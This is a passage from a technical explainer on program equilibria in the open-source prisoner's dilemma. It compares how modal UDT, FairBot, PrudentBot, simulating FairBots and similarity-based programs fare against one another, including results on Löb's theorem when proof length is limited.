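Two defect-first agents using PA also get 2 each, but they are not an equilibrium. If one player switches to FairBot, the defect-first agent still cooperates and FairBot defects, so the player who switched gets 3. The other player gets 0 and would do better by switching to FairBot too, which would bring both payoffs back to 2. Two cooperate-first agents fail to be an equilibrium for the same reason.

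*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses a stricter standard, the *strong Nash equilibrium*, in which no group of players can all gain by switching together. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching. Strong equilibria do exist when the players submit modal agents, and the post's example is FairBot against PrudentBot. Two lower-bound agents are another example, because no change of programs can give one player more than 2 without giving the other less.

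Whether both players would prefer a lottery over who exploits whom depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, two players who each had an even chance of being the lone defector would average 2.5. The lower-bound agents would still be in equilibrium, but both players would prefer the lottery. The post works through a similar variant in which each player picks a program at random, and the programs are designed so that one always exploits the other. It proves that an equilibrium with the higher payoff exists, but only if the players choose among programs of unlimited rank. A program's rank is the number of layers of third-party tests it uses.

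### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

Exploiting CooperateBot gives the agent 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of the cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not becoming more dangerous. They argue that things in the world aren't labeled as agents or non-agents. Viruses and governments both show signs of pursuing goals, and almost anything that does could be described as a CooperateBot if we imagine broadly enough what it might have done instead. They also quote Binmore's view that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents".

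They make two exceptions. If a virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, the host might well negotiate with it. The virus would no longer be a CooperateBot, since its move would depend on the host's. If the host cared about the virus's welfare nearly as much as about keeping friends healthy, the payoffs would change and the situation would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

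The second exception may explain why many people feel that exploiting CooperateBot is wrong. A comment in the discussion of *My solution, which assumes computation is expensive* suggests that they feel empathy for the other player but have left it out of the payoffs. With the payoffs used here, suppose a player values each point the opponent gets at w points of their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperating is better in both cases, and therefore dominant, if w is more than one half. If outcomes were ranked as such a player ranks them, all three versions of modal UDT would cooperate with CooperateBot.

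This reply doesn't address the view that even a selfish player should return cooperation. But CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot, so a player who defects against it isn't betraying any trust specific to that player.

A selfish player may still have a practical reason not to exploit CooperateBot, because of how other programs respond. Suppose someone must submit either the lower-bound version or FairBot to a tournament whose other entrants are CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots. The lower-bound version gets one point more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and one point less against each FairBot or PrudentBot, so it is the better entry only if CooperateBots outnumber FairBots and PrudentBots combined. The defect-first version gets two points less than FairBot against each FairBot or PrudentBot, so it is the better entry only if there are more than twice as many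 CooperateBots as FairBots and PrudentBots combined.

PrudentBot would be a better entry than either, because it exploits CooperateBot and still cooperates with FairBot. But the tournament might also include programs that cooperate exactly when PA proves that their opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot gets 2 against such a program and PrudentBot gets 1. If these programs outnumber CooperateBots, PrudentBot loses more by exploiting CooperateBot than it gains, so FairBot is the better entry.

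Modal UDT can't take any of this into account, because it treats each match as the whole situation. Its designer would have to consider which opponents it is likely to meet. Barasz and colleagues expect contrived opponents to be rare, which seems plausible for natural phenomena, but less so for a tournament in which people write programs with each other's entries in mind.

### A program that plays modal UDT's own move

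Modal UDT doesn't exploit one kind of unconditional cooperator, the *imitator*. Against any opponent, the imitator works out what modal UDT would play against the imitator and plays that. The copier discussed earlier instead runs whichever opponent it is playing.

When the imitator plays modal UDT, its move is by definition the same as the agent's. PA can prove this from the code, so the agent cooperates, as it does with a copy, and the imitator therefore cooperates too. The imitator's move doesn't depend on its opponent, so it cooperates with everyone. Modal UDT gets 2 against it, while DefectBot gets 3.

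The LessWrong user dankane, in *All of dankane's Comments + Replies*, used this program to argue that UDT can lose to causal decision theory (CDT). A CDT agent considers only what its action causes, so it treats the other player's move as fixed and always defects in this game. In dankane's view, the imitator is just CooperateBot "coded in a funny way", and nobody in the game reads the player's mind, because the imitator plays the same move whichever program it faces.

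Other users defended UDT. One, lackofcheese, argued that the imitator's move does depend on UDT's choice. If UDT defected, the imitator would too and UDT would get 1, so UDT is right to cooperate. Another, nshepperd, replied that a program containing a perfect copy of the player does read that player's mind. CDT does better only because the imitator contains an algorithm other than CDT, and nshepperd didn't see this as an advantage of CDT's reasoning.

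To support this, nshepperd considered an imitator of CDT. A CDT agent defects against it and gets 1, though it would have got 2 by cooperating. dankane answered that this imitator is just DefectBot, and that no choice by the CDT agent could make it cooperate. dankane added that the agent's cooperating is a false premise, from which one can prove "all sorts of wonderful things", including that the agent wins an astronomically large prize. A third user, hairyfigment, thought this reply simply assumed that dankane's way of posing the question was right.

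The two sides compare different things. dankane holds the opponent fixed and replaces the player, so CDT also faces the imitator of UDT and gets 3. UDT's defenders have each theory face its own imitator, so UDT gets 2 and CDT gets 1. dankane makes the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the second box is full if and only if UDT would take one box. CDT takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than UDT gets.

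The defenders also suggested that UDT could use irrelevant details to tell whether it was the real player or the copy inside the imitator. For example, if the real player was red and the copy was blue, UDT could defect. dankane conceded this but proposed an imitator that runs UDT with randomly chosen irrelevant experiences.

The defence based on mind reading is weaker in provability logic, because the imitator has a much simpler equivalent there. The defect-first agent cooperates with its copy exactly when PA is consistent, so its imitator cooperates with every opponent under the same condition. The program "cooperate if PA is consistent" is therefore behaviourally equivalent to the imitator, even though it contains no copy of any agent. By the theorem that modal agents respond only to behaviour, the defect-first agent must cooperate with this program too.

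| Level | Defect-first | "Cooperate if PA is consistent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D |
| 1 | C | C |
| 2 on | C | C |

The agent proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and acts on it, though it is hard to see how its choice could influence whether PA is consistent. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* warns that "implies" in this sense "doesn't denote real dependence". The agent also proves that if it defects, its opponent defects. This holds only because PA would have to be inconsistent for the agent to defect here.

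This counts in dankane's favour, but the failure is limited. The cooperate-first version gets 3 against the same imitator, as do FairBot and PrudentBot. So does the defect-first version if it searches for proofs in PA+1, which proves that the imitator cooperates. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* leads us to expect this, because the imitator's move is fixed and the payoff therefore depends only on what the player does. Modal UDT does as well as any rival on such problems if its proof system is strong enough.

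As with the "evil" problems, no single proof system in the sequence is strong enough for every case. A defect-first agent using PA+1 will cooperate with a program that cooperates exactly when PA+1 is consistent, and the same happens with each stronger system. Adding true consistency axioms can correct the agent's mistake against any particular imitator, but not against FairBot.

### CliqueBot, JustBot and TrollBot

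These three programs respond to facts about their opponent other than its move in the present match.

CliqueBot defects against every version of modal UDT because their texts differ from its own. PA proves this by comparing the texts, so the match goes as it does against DefectBot, and both players get 1.

JustBot, which tests how its opponent treats FairBot, is behaviourally equivalent to FairBot and so gets the same results against modal UDT. But Barasz and colleagues point out that JustBot is exploitable. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text provably cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it. The program defects against JustBot because JustBot's text is different. FairBot can't be exploited in this way. Two programs that treat every opponent alike can therefore differ in whether they are exploitable, because an opponent may treat them differently. Modal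 agents treat JustBot and FairBot the same way, so no version of modal UDT can exploit JustBot.

TrollBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. PA can't prove this of any version of modal UDT, so TrollBot defects. Its decision depends only on a different match, so the agent can't change it by cooperating and should defect. The lower-bound version defects and gets 1, while the other two versions cooperate and get 0. As with the disguised defector, TrollBot cooperates at level 0, so PA can't prove that TrollBot defects.

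Below are the agent's payoffs against these programs and against the imitator of the defect-first version, along with the most any program could get.

| Opponent | Defect-first | Cooperate-first | Lower-bound | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| JustBot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| TrollBot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Imitator of defect-first | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

No single program gets the highest possible payoff against all four of CliqueBot, JustBot, TrollBot and DefectBot. The only way to get 2 against CliqueBot is to submit CliqueBot, which gets 1 against JustBot and TrollBot. A program can get 3 against TrollBot by storing DefectBot's text and cooperating only with an opponent whose text matches it, but it then gets 0 against DefectBot.

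### Why no program is best against everyone

Barasz and colleagues argue that no program gets the highest possible payoff against every opponent. For any program P, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except P. Against that opponent, P gets at most 1, while DefectBot gets 3. An opponent can punish or reward any feature of a program's text in this way, even one that doesn't affect how the program plays.

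Allowing only modal agents, which can't respond to text, doesn't solve the problem, because TrollBot and WaitFairBot are both modal agents.

Unexploitability is a weaker standard than doing best against every opponent, and the lower-bound version of modal UDT meets it. DefectBot meets it too, so it can't be all we want from a program. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether there is a natural standard between the two that some program can meet.

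One of their suggestions goes slightly beyond modal agents. It is a program that would cooperate if some formal system proved that its opponent cooperates with it and that, assuming some other system is consistent, the opponent is unexploitable. The program would not cooperate with CooperateBot, because CooperateBot is exploitable, so it wouldn't need a particular test case such as DefectBot. But in the setting used here, where opponents can consult a halting oracle, the program would need a system stronger than every PA+n to prove that even FairBot is unexploitable.

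## What remains when proofs must be short, or when programs simulate each other?

Modal UDT still cooperates with an exact copy of itself when it can look only for short proofs. It also cooperates with a program that simulates it and copies its move. The agents described so far could find any proof, however long, but a program that can run has to stop searching at some proof length, such as a million characters.

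The level-by-level method doesn't cover searches with a limit on proof length. The results below for modal UDT come from applying the agent's rules directly, with each search limited to proofs of at most k characters.

### An exact copy is still easy

Against an exact copy, X and Y are the same sentence, and "X implies X" has a very short proof. The proof has to mention the program, whose code includes the limit k, but a limit of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write. The proof therefore fits within any reasonable limit.

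In all three versions, the searches before this one still fail, because a success would mean PA had proved something false. Each version therefore cooperates because of the tautology.

Without a limit on the agent's proof search, PA can't prove that the agent cooperates with its copy. With a limit, the agent's whole run is a finite calculation, so PA can prove the result by writing the calculation out. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the proof that a search fails may be longer than the search's limit. Here it has to be longer, because the agent would defect if it found a proof of X within k characters.

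### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Two FairBots have a harder task, because each must find a proof that the other cooperates. One might expect both to run out of room and defect. When Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% gave that answer. But the FairBots cooperate if k is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem that Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved for proofs of limited length:

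> Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Here p(k) is a statement about the number k, and f(k) is a length limit that grows with k. The theorem assumes that the proof system can write k in about log k characters, as binary notation does, and can abbreviate long expressions. It also assumes that if a statement has a proof of a given length, the system can prove that this proof exists, in a proof that is not too much longer. Finally, f(k) must grow fast enough to leave room for proving that a proof of about log k characters exists.

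Critch's argument follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of proof lengths. It uses a second limit, g(k), which is much smaller than f(k) but still grows faster than log k. Let ψ(k) be the sentence "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose ψ(k) has such a proof. Then PA can check it, and so can prove that it exists.
2. Combining that fact with ψ(k) gives a proof of p(k), which still fits within f(k) characters if k is large.
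3. By the theorem's premise, p(k) is then true. This establishes ψ(k), and the same argument covers all large k at once.
4. The general argument has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. So for large k, ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and p(k) follows.

For FairBots, p(k) is the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both FairBots find it and cooperate, so the premise holds.

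Critch expected the cost of checking a proof to be roughly proportional to its length in practical systems. Duclaux and colleagues fixed one particular system, an extension of PA, and proved a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This bound suffices because the argument only requires checking proofs that are very short compared with k. Neither paper calculates how large k has to be, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a million characters would be enough.

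### Programs with different texts and limits

Critch also proved that FairBots with different texts and different limits cooperate, provided both limits are large. Each FairBot needs an extra allowance that depends on the length of its opponent's code. Without it, a FairBot with a small limit might not have room to write down an opponent whose limit is an enormous number. The theorem covers any program that cooperates whenever there is a proof, within this allowance, that its opponent cooperates.

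*AI cooperation in practice* poses a similar puzzle. Two programs each look for a proof that they both return the same value, and cooperate if they find one. Their proof systems and limits on proof length may differ. If both use PA with large limits of similar size, they cooperate for much the same reason FairBots do. A short proof that both cooperate would give each program the proof it needs, so Critch's theorem applies.

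For modal UDT, suppose two lower-bound agents have the same limit but different texts, and both search for a proof of the same sentence "X or Y", written identically, so that the searches succeed or fail together. The earlier argument for reworded programs then applies, with Critch's theorem in place of Löb's. For all large enough limits, there is a short proof of X ↔ Y, and both agents cooperate.

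The proof must still fit within the length limit. It has to cover both programs' texts, so it may be very long if one of them is needlessly complicated. If neither agent finds this proof or any other proof of the implication it needs, both defect and get 1. Exact copies don't have this problem, because the proof of "X implies X" doesn't depend on how the program works.

The argument also fails if the limits differ, because a proof of "X or Y" might then fit within one agent's limit but not the other's. The agents would have to prove that this doesn't happen.

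### Some surprising matches

Critch and colleagues studied four programs with limited searches. One is FairBot, which they call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The others are:

- CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects.
- CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is the lower-bound version of modal UDT without its search for a payoff of 3.
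- DIMCID, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates.

The table gives their moves for large limits, with the row program's move first. It combines the results of Critch and colleagues with later ones by Duclaux and colleagues.

| | FairBot | CUPOD | CIMCIC | DIMCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | CC | DC | CC | DD |
| **CUPOD** | CD | DD | open | DD |
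| **CIMCIC** | CC | open | CC | DD |
| **DIMCID** | DD | DD | DD | DD |

Two CUPODs defect against each other, with or without a limit on proof length, even though CUPOD looks like the friendliest of the four programs. It cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and it never defects against a program that cooperates.

FairBot even exploits CUPOD, as Critch and colleagues had conjectured. Exchanging C and D everywhere in FairBot's code gives CUPOD, which suggests that the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one defecting. But Critch and colleagues noticed that the proof checker itself might not treat the letters C and D alike. Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap with a proof system in which exchanging the two actions turns any proof into another of the same length. The level-by-level method gives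 the same result for the versions without limits on proof length.

DIMCID seems designed to defect only when its opponent would exploit it, but it defects against everyone once its proof-length limit is large enough. If it can prove that it defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is vacuously true, and DIMCID defects because of this spurious counterfactual. By the limited version of Löb's theorem, a proof that it defects therefore exists. Critch and colleagues gave DIMCID's match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise, and their answer, mutual cooperation, is wrong.

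### The cost of proving that a search fails

The outcome of CUPOD against CIMCIC remains open because it depends on how hard it is to prove that a limited search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show with a small example that such a proof doesn't always fit within the search's own limit. Their program looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The search can't succeed, because the program would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the program defects, but no proof of at most k characters can show that it does.

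Nobody knows how much longer such proofs have to be. The answer depends on the length of the shortest proof that PA cannot prove a contradiction in at most n characters. That length is known to be at least a small power of n, but whether a proof of about n characters exists is an open question.

This question also arises for PrudentBot. FairBot passes PrudentBot's second test, against DefectBot, only if PrudentBot can prove that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. Without length limits, PrudentBot can prove this in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues define a version in which both tests have the same length limit, and they could not determine whether this version cooperates with FairBot or with its own copy.

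Giving the second test a much larger limit avoids the problem. If FairBot's search against DefectBot fails, PrudentBot can find a proof that writes out the whole failed search. If the search succeeds, PA has proved something false, and PrudentBot can find a proof of anything. The second test succeeds either way, and this argument is short enough for FairBot to find. PrudentBot's move then depends only on its first test, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate as two FairBots do.

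The same consideration changes modal UDT's match with FairBot. Suppose FairBot's limit is slightly lower than the agent's. If FairBot found a proof of X, the agent could extend it by one step into a proof of "X or Y" and would defect, making X false. So FairBot finds no proof and defects, and the lower-bound version gets 1, as it does without limits.

If FairBot's limit is vastly higher than the agent's, all three versions cooperate with it, much as they do with the FairBot whose proofs PA can't check. The agent's run is a finite calculation, and FairBot's limit allows a proof that writes out every step. So if the agent cooperates, FairBot finds a proof and cooperates too. This reasoning is short, provided FairBot's code states its limit briefly, for example as a power of a power of ten. The agent can therefore prove "X implies Y", and the rest of the argument is as before.

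The agent gets 2 here and still gets 3 against CooperateBot. It can tell the two apart because it doesn't have room to confirm a proof as long as FairBot's. A FairBot that searched through every proof up to that length would be impractically slow, but the proof it needs is just a record of the agent's calculation, so it could run the agent and copy its move instead.

### Simulating the opponent

Two programs that simply run each other never stop. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a FairBot that cooperates without running anything with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the opponent's move. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) calls this program the ε-grounded Fair Bot. We will call it the simulating FairBot.

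Suppose two simulating FairBots with ε = 0.1 play each other. The first has a one in ten chance of cooperating outright. Otherwise it runs the second, which also has a one in ten chance, and so on. The chain contains ten programs on average, and the chance that it goes beyond fifty is about 0.5%. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

Against DefectBot, the simulating FairBot cooperates one time in ten. It averages 0.9, and DefectBot averages 1.2. It is therefore slightly exploitable, but DefectBot would have got 2 by cooperating. More generally, a program that cooperates with probability p gets an average of

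> 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is less than one half, this is highest at p = 1, so two simulating FairBots are a program equilibrium. Oesterheld's limit on ε is two thirds because the paper uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

Modal UDT does better against this FairBot than against the one that looks for proofs. Let Y mean "the simulating FairBot is certain to cooperate". By the program's definition, Y holds exactly when the agent cooperates, so PA proves X ↔ Y. All three versions cooperate and get 2, as they do against their own copies. A limit on proof length makes little difference, because the proof is short and doesn't require Löb's theorem.

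Simulation also works when the opponent's code is too obscure to prove anything about. Critch and colleagues answer the objection that proof search is too slow by noting that a program can choose which proofs to try first. If two FairBots started with the standard proof of their own cooperation, they would finish almost at once.

With more than two players, the original design often fails to stop. If each program simulates both others and ε is 0.1, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process has only a one in nine chance of ever ending. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a design that avoids this. Each program first draws a random "time step". At step zero it moves immediately. At later steps it simulates all the players at every earlier step and bases its move on what they did. Because it controls the random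 numbers that the simulated programs receive, it can set them to earlier steps, so the process must end. The match then resembles a repeated game, although the players really move only once.

If these programs share a source of random numbers, their equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. This is nearly the whole range in Tennenholtz's theorem. If each program has its own random numbers, no simulation-based design can reach all of that range in every game. A player may deviate only some of the time, and the others may not all notice in the same match. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates can deter cheating only if two of them hire a lawyer at the same time, and they can't coordinate well enough to deter everyone.

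This problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma used here. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. Cooper and colleagues prove that when payoffs add up in this way, programs with separate random numbers can reach any pair of payoffs that independent moves can produce, as long as each player gets more than 1.

### Which programs cooperate with one another?

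Oesterheld shows that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the simulating FairBot all cooperate with one another, and that each pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

The simulating FairBot fails PrudentBot's original test because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot relaxes the test, requiring only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some probability θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the simulating FairBot still cooperates with probability ε.

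These results assume no limit on proof length, which matters mainly for PrudentBot. Under the same assumption, modal UDT cooperates with only one of the four opponents. The lower-bound version gets 2 against the simulating FairBot and 1 against each of the others, including CIMCIC, which is equivalent to FairBot when proofs can have any length.

### Measuring similarity

Duclaux and colleagues describe another approach, which Oesterheld and coauthors proposed in 2023. Each program receives only a number measuring how different it is from its opponent, and uses it to set its probability of cooperating. For example, both players might submit programs that cooperate if the difference is below some threshold. A player who switched to DefectBot would raise the difference above the threshold, so the opponent would defect and the player would get 1 instead of 2.

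Unlike provable equality, which is all or nothing, a similarity threshold can tolerate small differences, but it may also tolerate differences that matter. For example, a text comparison would rate the defect-first and cooperate-first versions of modal UDT as nearly identical, even though one exploits the other when there are no limits on proof length.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, mutual defection is the only outcome of an equilibrium in which each player submits a single program. The measure therefore has to reflect changes in how a program plays.

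Further experiments tested how much information programs need about each other, using a library of eight programs. Each player's program receives a set of probabilities for which of the eight it is facing. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is high enough. The probabilities are based on differences in either the programs' play or their code. The experiments measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove.

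Programs that require 50% confidence can sustain full cooperation once transparency reaches 0.14 for comparisons of behaviour, or 0.07 for comparisons of code. If they require 80%, the threshold for comparisons of behaviour is 0.48. Below these thresholds, no equilibrium has full cooperation. These figures apply if proofs of failed searches don't fit within the programs' limits. If the proofs do fit, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. Programs that require complete certainty can sustain full cooperation only if they can identify exactly which program they are facing.
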